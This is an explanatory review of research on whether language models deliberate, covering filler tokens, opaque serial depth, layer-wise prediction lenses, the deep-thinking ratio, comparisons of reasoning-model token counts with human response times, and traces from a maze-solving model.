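Filler tokens help because every token goes through all the layers and later tokens can use the results. With 300 filler tokens, the model has hundreds of extra positions to work on the question before it answers. But each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, even at earlier positions. The filler is also fixed in advance, so the model can't use it to write down a result and start again from the bottom layer, as it can with a chain of thought. Filler therefore lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps that depend on each other.

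It is less clear what models do with this extra computation. They might work on several possible answers at once and pick the best, which would be deliberation. They might also retrieve the same fact at several positions, so that one failure matters less, or do arithmetic more accurately. Greenblatt's mathematics results were consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro added several recalled numbers after the same filler. With six numbers and a typical total of 288, it came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time. Errors that small suggest a rough parallel sum more than a choice among candidates.

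Filler increases the total compute, but the experimenter decides by how much. The model gets the same 300 numbers whether the question is easy or hard, so the amount of compute doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A study of rhyming gives better evidence that a language model can hold competing candidates in one pass. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into parts that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found parts for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

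When researchers suppressed the model's representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had therefore identified possible endings before it began the line, and the leading one shaped the words before it.

These results show more than a correct answer to a chain of facts would, because two proposals were present and removing one let the other take its place. How the model ranked them is less clear. "Rabbit" may have been ahead because it fits a line about a carrot, which would be an evaluation, or just because it was the more strongly associated word. Either way, the pass at the end of the first line used no more compute than it would have with only one possible ending.

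### A limit on hidden steps

Even if compute use can't reveal what happens inside a forward pass, researchers can work out how much could happen there. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent computations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. In an ordinary language model, the chain ends whenever the model writes a token, because people can read it. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens can therefore carry out a very long computation while its opaque serial depth stays low.

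Opaque depth depends on which intermediate results people can interpret. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that produces text by refining a whole block of tokens over several rounds. If people can't interpret what passes from one round to the next, the upper bound on the model's opaque depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If they can, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B. Looped models also increase opaque depth by repeating the same layers before each token.

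*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for what counts as readable. Developers can calculate this version of opaque serial depth before training a model, from its design and how they plan to train and use it. Ordinary later training, such as reinforcement learning, doesn't change the value.

Depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but it doesn't show what the model does within that limit. Two networks with the same design can have the same depth even if one deliberates and the other has learned a single reflex. A network with low depth may still deliberate, because weighing many options need not take many steps. If it compares candidates in pairs, with all the comparisons in each round made at the same time, it can find the best of 1,024 in ten rounds. Low depth does rule out a long hidden search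 in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Yet the difficulty of the maths problems that models can solve immediately has risen quickly. The two trends come from partly different sets of models, but together they suggest that most of the progress came from doing more useful work in about the same number of steps. Better amortised solutions and better parallel evaluation would each have this effect.

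## Does the layer at which a prediction settles show effort?

The layer at which a prediction settles is a poor measure of effort, because it also depends on what kind of word comes next and on how researchers read predictions from the layers. A standard transformer runs all its layers for every token, so the settling layer can at best show how much compute the model needed, not how much it used. If a 32-layer model's prediction settles at layer 12, the other 20 layers still run but don't change it.

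### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A language model's last step converts the activations from its final layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens, which applies this step to the activations from an earlier layer. The result is the prediction the model would make without the remaining layers.

Training fits the output step to the final layer, so the output step may decode earlier layers incorrectly, since they can hold the same information in another form. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small translation for each layer, trained to make that layer's prediction match the final one as closely as possible.

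The choice of lens can change which tokens a model's early layers appear to favour. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the first layers of several models seemed to favour less common tokens under the logit lens. Under the tuned lens, however, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the". To check that the tuned lens had not created this pattern, they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still one of the two most frequent predictions in the early layers.

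### Stopping at a confident layer

Early-exit networks use intermediate predictions to save compute. BranchyNet, from 2016, added outputs partway through image-recognition networks and stopped at the first one whose prediction was confident enough. In 2022, Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM) applied the idea to language models one token at a time. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a model that gave "the" a probability of 95% after layer 10 would output it and skip the remaining layers. Compute would then vary between tokens, as it does in networks with learned halting.

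Recent models offer little opportunity to stop early. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) used a stopping rule that compared each layer's scores with those of the final layer. This gave the models an unrealistic advantage, because a real early-exit system would not have computed the final layer yet. They looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, but the newer Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.18%, or about six layers per hundred tokens in a 32-layer model.

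Larger models and models without later fine-tuning generally had more potential for early exit. The pattern across layers depended mostly on the model and only weakly on the task. Effort should change with the problem, so this weak dependence on the task suggests that the pattern is a poor measure of effort.

The layer at which a prediction settles also depends on how settling is defined. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did best in Wei and colleagues' test, skipping 7.3% of its layers on MMLU. But *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) examined six models and found that gpt-oss-20B settled latest. Hu counted a token as settled from the layer after which the top prediction no longer changes. By that rule, 85% of gpt-oss-20B's tokens settled in the last quarter of its layers, compared with 33% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The two results are compatible because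 Wei and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B's scores as a whole resemble the final ones early on, while tokens with similar scores keep changing rank.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned settling depth into a measure of how hard a model thinks. For each token, they compare the prediction at layer l with the prediction at the last layer, L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

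D(l) = H((p(L) + p(l))/2) − ½H(p(L)) − ½H(p(l)).

Here p(l) is the set of probabilities read from layer l with the logit lens, and H is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical and largest if they have no tokens in common.

The settling depth is the first layer at which D is 0.5 or less. A token counts as deep if its settling depth is at least the depth fraction, 0.85, times the number of layers, rounded up. gpt-oss-120B has 36 layers, and 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, so its deep tokens are those that settle at layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of deep tokens in a response. If 30 of 200 tokens are deep, the ratio is 15%.

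The table shows two invented tokens in a ten-layer model. With a depth fraction of 0.8, a token is deep if it settles at layer 8 or later.

| Layer | Token A: divergence | Token B: divergence | Token B: running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
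| 7 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token A first crosses the threshold at layer 9, so it is deep. Token B crosses it at layer 3, moves away again and returns at layer 9, but the formula gives it a settling depth of 3. The running minimum makes the rule lenient, although Chen and colleagues say they use it to "enforce a strict notion of settling". A running minimum can never rise, so a single early crossing counts whatever happens afterwards. Token B looks more like a decision that the model revised, but the ratio counts it as easy.

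The threshold can also hide a change of answer. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a middle layer gives the second a probability of 80% while the last layer gives the first 90%. The divergence between these layers is about 0.40 with base-2 logarithms and 0.28 with natural logarithms. Both values are below the threshold, so the token counts as settled by the middle layer even though the leading answer changes later.

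A stricter rule fixes the problem with token B. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) require the divergence to stay below the threshold in all later layers, which would give token B a settling depth of 9. But they concluded that deep tokens were too common to be informative on their own. In three reasoning models, they separately identified tokens whose activations were unusually informative about the right answer. On average, 82% of these tokens were deep, but these tokens made up only about 1% to 10% of all deep tokens. The 82% also means little unless the share of deep tokens among all tokens is clearly lower than that.

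### Deep tokens and right answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether responses with a higher ratio were more often correct. They used eight model variants: gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B at three effort settings each, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant answered every question 25 times on four benchmarks, three of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science. For each variant and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five bins by ratio and measured how accuracy varied across them.

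The correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio and −0.594 for the number of tokens, so longer responses tended to be less accurate. The correlation for the best measure of the model's confidence averaged 0.605, close to the ratio's. Two of the ratio's 32 correlations were negative, both on problems from the 2024 AIME. They were −0.192 for gpt-oss-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

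Sorting responses into five bins makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual responses, because averaging removes most of the variation within each bin. It also leaves only five points for each correlation. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only 12 of the 32 do.

The results also depend on the measure of distance between predictions. For gpt-oss-120B at medium effort on the 2025 AIME, the correlation was 0.869 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Geiping and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to decide when Huginn should stop.

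Even a perfect correlation with accuracy would not show that the ratio measures deliberation. A model can recall the right answer without considering alternatives, or compare several answers and choose a wrong one. To validate the ratio, researchers would need networks for which other evidence already shows whether they compare alternatives, such as the Sokoban network.

The effort settings provide a more direct test. When Chen and colleagues raised the setting on gpt-oss-120B, the model became more accurate but its ratio fell, whereas a measure of effort should have risen. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the late layers. They also warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

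Because the ratio is a share, a long response can have a low ratio and still contain many deep tokens. Chen and colleagues show two responses to the same geometry problem. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 deep tokens. The right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 710 deep tokens. If each deep token represents a unit of effort, the model put more than five times as much effort into the wrong response.

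The ratio does have a practical use. Chen and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B start 48 responses to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took the most common answer. On the 2025 AIME, this gave 94.7% accuracy when they calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens, and 94.0% when they used whole responses. Because 50 tokens are barely enough to restate a geometry problem, the ratio may reflect how a response begins, such as whether it goes straight to the mathematics, more than the effort spent on the solution.

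### Do the layers resemble human thinking?

Another approach is to look for signs that one answer overtakes another between layers. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) looked for these signs in 18 open language models and two open vision models, across six domains including capital cities, animal categories and logical arguments. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known.

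At each layer, they scored the prediction by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. The score is negative when the wrong answer is ahead. They calculated two measures from it. "Change of mind" is how far the score recovers from its lowest negative value, counting only the recovery up to zero. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. If Chicago leads at layer 15, where the score is at its lowest, −2, and Springfield takes the lead for good at layer 20, the change of mind is 2 and the time to decision is 20. Unlike the deep-thinking ratio, these measures would register a switch from the wrong answer to the right one.

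Tempting wrong answers generally raised both measures, but did not raise change of mind for logical arguments or for questions about gender and occupation. On questions about capitals, the mid-sized OLMo 2 13B tended to favour the tempting city in its middle layers and the right one later. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting city throughout, while Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the right one throughout. The largest model's first proposal may already have been right, in which case this result would not show whether it can reject a bad one.

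Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people in the five domains for which they had human data. The human measures included accuracy, response times, how often people pressed backspace while typing an answer, and how far their mouse strayed towards the wrong option. The researchers first predicted each measure from the model's final output, using its uncertainty and its confidence in the right answer. Adding a measure of how the model's prediction changed across layers often improved the result, both with this baseline and with one that used the middle layer's prediction instead.

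So the layers contain information about human difficulty that the final output lacks. But many pairs of model and human measures showed almost no relationship, and larger models did not always match people better. Even a match would not establish deliberation, because a model could have the same difficulties as people but resolve them differently.

### Why might a prediction settle late?

Some words settle late just because they are less common. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so nearer layer 20. Early layers have little information about the context, so they favour common words by default. Most of these guesses are wrong, but when the next word really is "the", the prediction seems to settle at once, just as it would for a model that always guessed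 "the".

In an example from Chen and colleagues, predictions of words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while predictions of tokens after a plus or equals sign settled in later ones. A response with more equations and less connecting prose would therefore tend to have a higher deep-thinking ratio, which could explain part of the link between the ratio and accuracy. The tokens that settle late may well take more work to predict, but that work doesn't necessarily involve deliberation.

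The layer at which a prediction settles also depends on the token's position in the answer. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact three tokens long, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once a model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. The first token might settle late because the model is choosing between places, or just because retrieving one takes many layers.

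A poor readout can also make a prediction look late. If a middle layer holds the answer in a form that the logit lens can't decode, the answer will seem to appear only when a later layer translates it. Chen and colleagues' ratio could have this problem because it uses the logit lens. Hu and colleagues got similar results with the tuned lens on the models that had one available, so a poor readout is less likely to explain their findings.

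The best evidence that late layers evaluate candidates comes from multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues gave four models worked examples followed by a new question, and tracked how the possible answers ranked at each layer. On MMLU, the letters A to D usually rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network. After that, only their order changed, and the top prediction switched repeatedly among them. These changes are hard to attribute to word rarity, because all four letters were already near the top.

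They confirmed the two stages without relying on a lens. While Pythia-6.9B was answering a multiple-choice question from MMLU, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from a question that asks whether a text is positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The set of possible answers had therefore become fixed partway through the network.

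This resembles proposing options and then evaluating them, but the experiment shows only when the options become fixed, not how the model chooses among them. The late layers might compare the options, or they might work out the answer directly and attach the right letter. If the model goes through both stages on easy and hard questions alike, the fact that a prediction settles at a late layer can't show which answers took more deliberation.

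## Do reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer?

Reasoning models usually write more on problems that take people longer. Model output length and human response time match closely when averaged over many problems of one kind, but only loosely on single problems. Researchers can count the tokens in a chain of thought without decoding any layers, and human response times give an independent measure of how demanding each problem is. If tokens and times rise together, the model may be working harder on a problem for the same reasons people do.

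The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025), by Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues. They gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems from seven categories: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the model, because a model's running time depends more on hardware than on effort.

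De Varda and colleagues tested whether, within each task, the model used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation as 0.57, so token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times. Correlations for individual tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026). De Varda and colleagues also compared people's average time on each task with the model's average token count, and found a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and the model, and the grid puzzles took the most. Five other open models gave similar results.

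The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on seven points and a model could achieve it without adjusting its output to the difficulty of individual problems. A model that wrote 100 tokens for every sum and 5,000 for every grid puzzle would match people well across those two tasks, even though it wrote as much for 4 + 3 as for 47 + 38. The correlations within tasks are more informative, because the model has to write different amounts for problems of the same kind. But problem length could contribute to these too, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and gives the model more to restate.

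### Stories and social media posts

Two later studies used problems whose difficulty is harder to recognise from their form. With syllogisms, a model could learn which forms are hard and write more about them without searching for anything. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) therefore uses problems that ask for the best explanation of incomplete evidence. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that he jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the question doesn't show which answer is better or how hard the choice is.

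Arthur had 120 people each answer 40 of these 160 questions, and gave all 160 to seven reasoning models. Longer questions took people much longer, so Arthur removed the effect of question length from both people's times and the amount the models wrote. The remaining correlations between the two ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model and had to be told to think step by step, reached 0.20. This was not reliably lower than the 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from training a model to reason at length.

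Arthur also ran three of the models repeatedly with some randomness and averaged the token counts. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur attributes this to letting the models explore several lines of reasoning. But averaging would raise the correlation even if no single run became more like human thinking. If chance accounted for a little under half of the variation in one run's token counts, averaging 25 runs would produce the whole increase.

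Davidson's problems have no correct answer. He asked 1,854 people which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs, and six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts shared a format but differed in the slur they contained, if any, and in details such as the topic, the user's apparent race and the number of likes. Davidson could make a choice harder in advance by giving both posts the same slur. When the slurs matched, people took 31% longer, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 51% more tokens, and Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 306% more. The increases for the other four models were in between.

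How close the match looks depends heavily on how many decisions go into each average.

| Comparison | What each point represents | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| de Varda and colleagues, within tasks | One problem | 0.34 to 0.89 |
| de Varda and colleagues, across tasks | One of seven kinds of problem | 0.97 |
| Arthur | One question, averaged over about 30 people | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Davidson, single decisions | One decision by one person | 0.15 to 0.19 |
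| Davidson, grouped by slurs, topics and users | About six decisions | 0.35 to 0.41 |
| Davidson, grouped by slurs and topics | About 64 decisions | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Davidson, grouped by slurs | About 970 decisions | 0.85 to 0.93 |

One person's time on one decision varies for many reasons, such as reading speed and attention, and averaging removes much of that noise. But averaging alone didn't produce the match. When Davidson grouped the decisions at random, keeping the group sizes the same, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. The models write more on the kinds of choice people find hard, but the length of one chain of thought poorly predicts how long one person will take on that decision.

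Davidson's results also give some idea of what the extra text contains. Three people read 200 of Gemini's summaries of its own reasoning. When the slurs were the same, 95% of the summaries mentioned the posts' topics, compared with 78% when the slurs differed. Gemini also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were the same. It would produce this pattern if it compared the posts on the most important feature first and considered the others only if that didn't settle the matter. This would count as deliberation, because Gemini would be evaluating both posts. However, the summaries may not describe how Gemini reached its decision. Davidson and Arthur also supplied both options, so their models had to evaluate proposals but not generate them.

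### Does the model need the extra text?

Three letters to PNAS in 2026 questioned whether the correlations mean much. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on six of the original tasks, at several effort settings and without any chain of thought. Accuracy hardly changed in five of them. They argued that if the tokens reflected the thinking that people need for these problems, more tokens should have raised accuracy and fewer should have lowered it.

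More tokens would not necessarily help on easy problems, just as people don't add 4 and 3 more accurately by taking a minute over it. The condition with no chain of thought is more damaging, because if a model does about as well without one, it mostly didn't need the compute it used to write the text, and the computation that decided its answers took place within a forward pass.

Vankov and colleagues also compared token counts on 12 sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same amount for both. They think models learn from training examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, and may reproduce those lengths. Length would then be a learned habit, and not evidence of how hard the model is working.

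De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and reflect several sources of difficulty in arithmetic. As Hu and Wang summarise the reply, models write more on more complex problems, and a long trace for a trivial problem shows only that traces have a minimum length. Hu and Wang tested this with 168 arithmetic problems and two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They compared addition with subtraction, two numbers with three, one digit with two, and problems that need no carrying with problems that do. Across three effort settings, the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. But the settings barely changed the token counts on arithmetic, so this is closer to 16 comparisons made three times than to 48 independent ones.

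Carrying gave the most detailed match between people and models. It reliably slowed people when sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, reliably writing more for carrying only when the sums were in digits. The smaller model showed it less clearly. It is hard to see why a habit of writing more about harder-looking problems would produce this difference. Still, carrying adds a step to a sum without adding an alternative to consider, so a model could show this pattern without deliberating.

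Some evidence also counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation of where the lengths come from. Y. Hu and colleagues had trained smaller models to imitate the traces of reasoning models, which had themselves learned by being rewarded for correct answers. Hu and Wang report that the imitators' token counts correlated with human times at 0.34 on average, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. If copying examples of the right length were enough, the imitators should have matched human times about as well as the models they copied. Davidson adds that training with rewards mostly uses problems with checkable answers, yet token counts also match human times on judgements about offensive posts. He concedes that the models may have learned a general tendency to write more about ambiguous comparisons.

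### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang mainly wanted to know whether the match with people depends on how hard a model is told to think. They ran both models at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles. Across tasks, the correlation with human times was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model, but changed very little with effort.

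They concluded that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only limits how much it can write. If so, a model will use 150 tokens on a problem that needs 150, whether the limit is 1,000 or 10,000.

But the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they wrote almost exactly as much at high effort as at low. The differences were larger in formal logic and relational reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had written that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. If token counts are nearly the same at every setting, their correlation with anything else will be nearly the same too.

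The statistical tests are also inconclusive. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if effort changes the match with how likely they are if it doesn't. The factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference, which is below the ratio of three that by convention counts as moderate evidence. The correlation of 0.89 comes from only six tasks, so the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.28 to 0.99.

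Harder problems might give a different result. Chen and colleagues found that raising the setting made gpt-oss-120b more accurate on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, so the tasks in the human comparison may just be too easy for the setting to matter.

Even if training determines how much a model writes about each kind of problem, the model could still deliberate while writing. A chess player may spend ten minutes on a certain type of position out of habit, but still use that time to deliberate by comparing moves.

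### What happens when an attempt fails?

De Varda and colleagues compared token counts with the times of people who solved each problem, which leaves out failed attempts. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked at both successful and failed attempts. He separates registering difficulty, which means spending longer on harder problems, from allocating further work, which means deciding how long to continue once a problem has turned out to be hard. Two systems could rank problems identically by difficulty while one gives up quickly on the hard ones and the other keeps going.

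For the grid puzzles, Wang had 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles, and attempts by several reasoning models at many of the same ones. The models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between trace length and human time. On the same puzzle, people who succeeded had spent about 27% longer than people who failed, while models that succeeded had written about 21% less than models that failed.

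Wang's main estimate combines the two groups in one regression:

log t = α + βc + β′(c × M) + agent effect + puzzle effect.

Here t is the time or number of tokens, c is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The coefficient β is the effect of success on people's log time, and β′ is how much that effect differs for models. The puzzle effect allows for some puzzles taking longer than others. Wang estimated β′ at −0.66 log units, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since exp(−0.66) ≈ 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed durations was about half as large for models as for people.

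Wang suggests that people tend to stop when further work seems pointless, while models continue. People's edits to the grids partly support this. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early while others worked hard and still failed. Failed model traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

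Careful people may both take longer and solve more puzzles, which could explain the human results without anyone having decided to give up. The data can't rule this out because they don't identify who made each attempt. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the 21% compares different models on the same puzzle, not several attempts by one model. The models also failed most of the time, with QwQ-32B getting 380 of 400 puzzles wrong and DeepSeek-R1 237 of 298.

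The results for intuitive reasoning went in the same direction, with an estimate of −0.41. For relational reasoning, the result for models depended on the analysis. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups, by 0.42 log units for people and 0.31 for models. When he analysed them together on 58 shared problems, the figure was 0.47 for people but −0.50 for models. The models' traces had not changed, but the joint analysis estimated how long each problem should take mostly from the much larger human sample, and the models' failures looked long by that standard. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on this task, too few to tell whether its failures really were longer.

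A system that deliberates persistently would write a lot when it fails, because it would keep rejecting its own proposals. But a system can also get stuck without considering alternatives. For example, the program that halves its error at each step would run until someone stopped it if an input kept the error from shrinking. The failed traces on relational reasoning look more like this second kind of failure, since a larger share of their five-word sequences were repeats than in successful traces.

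Wang proposes giving the same model many attempts at each problem, with randomly assigned token limits, and measuring accuracy at each limit. This would show whether the extra writing seen in long failures is a reasonable risk because it sometimes produces a correct answer, or rarely helps.

### Can different processes produce the same ordering?

In the other two letters to PNAS, Dujmović and Y. Hu ask what even a perfect correlation could show. Dujmović compares a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. A longer journey takes both of them longer, but that tells us nothing about how either one moves. Y. Hu argues that the written text may help the model produce its next words without faithfully representing the computation behind them.

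De Varda and colleagues accept much of this. In reply to Dujmović, they defend the match between models and people at what they call the rational level, which concerns how a system should distribute its effort across problems, not the steps it uses to solve them. Two very different systems could both learn to put more effort into problems that need it. In reply to Hu, they argue that a trace can measure effort well without faithfully recording the reasoning, just as people's spoken accounts of their thinking are imperfect.

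These replies support the original finding, but they also limit its use for detecting deliberation, because whether a model deliberates depends on what steps it takes. Three models could each write 200 tokens on an easy problem, 600 on a harder one and 1,500 on the hardest for different reasons. The first might propose and reject answers until it finds a good one. The second might carry out a single calculation that has more steps for harder problems. The third might fix its answer in its first forward pass and then write as much as it was trained to write for problems of that kind. Their token counts would match human times equally well, but only the first model would be deliberating in its text.

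A poor match wouldn't rule out deliberation either. Models and people find different things hard, so a model might compare several answers to a question that people answer immediately. The grid puzzles show how large this difference can be, since models failed most of the ones Wang examined.

The ordering is more informative when a problem is hard only because its options are close, since a system can't respond to closeness without some information about how each option rates. Davidson's models wrote a lot when both posts contained the same slur, but they could have detected that just by matching words. Their long responses to different slurs of similar severity are stronger evidence. Grok 4, for instance, used over ten times as many tokens to compare a homophobic post with a racist one as to compare a racist post with one that had no slur. With identical slurs left out, the correlation between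 people and models across combinations of slurs was still 0.72 to 0.88.

The simplest explanation is that the models rate how offensive each post is and write more when the ratings are close. But they might have learned which combinations of slurs call for a long discussion, without rating either post. Even if they do rate both, they may do so in the first forward pass, before writing anything.

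## What besides difficulty makes a chain of thought long or short?

The length of a chain of thought also depends on how familiar the problem is, how developers trained the model, which settings the user chose, and chance. Any of these can make a model write more without making it weigh more alternatives.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied the role of familiarity using a model that learned to write out a search. They trained a language model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with its shortest route and a written record, or trace, of how the search algorithm A* had found it. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest estimated route length, which is the number of steps taken to reach the cell plus the number that would remain if there were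 no walls. The trace has an entry for each cell A* lists and each cell it explores, so its length measures how much work A* did.

The model found a valid route through 80% of 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, and its traces tended to be longer where A*'s were longer. Palod and colleagues then gave it 100 grids with no walls. It found a valid route in only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. On mazes from another generator, the length of its traces had no visible relation to the length of A*'s.

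Empty grids are easier for people than for A*. In open space, every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal has the same estimated route length. If the rectangle is ten cells by ten, A* may explore between 19 and all 100 cells, depending on how it breaks ties. The training mazes had exactly one route between any two points, so the model had never seen open space. Palod and colleagues also judged the link between trace length and difficulty partly by whether the model's traces were about as long as A*'s. This is too strict, because traces that were always twice as long would still track difficulty perfectly. Even allowing for both points, a trace that never ends on an empty grid does not track difficulty.

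A* deliberates, since it lists candidate cells, ranks them and explores the best. The model learned to write text in the form of this search. On unfamiliar grids it kept writing, but the text no longer led it to the goal. Its longest traces were a sign that it was failing to find the goal, though an observer could easily have mistaken them for a thorough search.

It is unclear how far this result applies to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. The maze model was trained only to imitate, so nothing in its training penalised a trace for failing to reach the goal. A reasoning model is rewarded only if its final answer is right, which discourages traces that stop too early or never end. It has also been trained on a vast range of text, so few problems are as unfamiliar to it as open space was to the maze model. Palod and colleagues argue that rewarding the final answer puts no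 direct pressure on the text before it, so length need not follow difficulty in these models either. Yet models trained this way wrote more on problems that people found harder, even on Davidson's social media posts.

### Why shorter attempts do better

Chance affects length because a reasoning model picks its words with some randomness, so it can write 3,000 tokens on a question one time and 12,000 the next. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open models answer each question 20 times. The table gives their results on three sets of competition mathematics problems. The first three columns of figures compare attempts at the same question, and the last two compare questions sorted by how often the model got them right.

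| Model | Accuracy, shortest attempt | Accuracy, random attempt | Accuracy, longest attempt | Tokens, easiest third | Tokens, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 5,700 | 16,600 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 5,300 | 15,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 8,400 | 22,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 13,000 | 28,400 |

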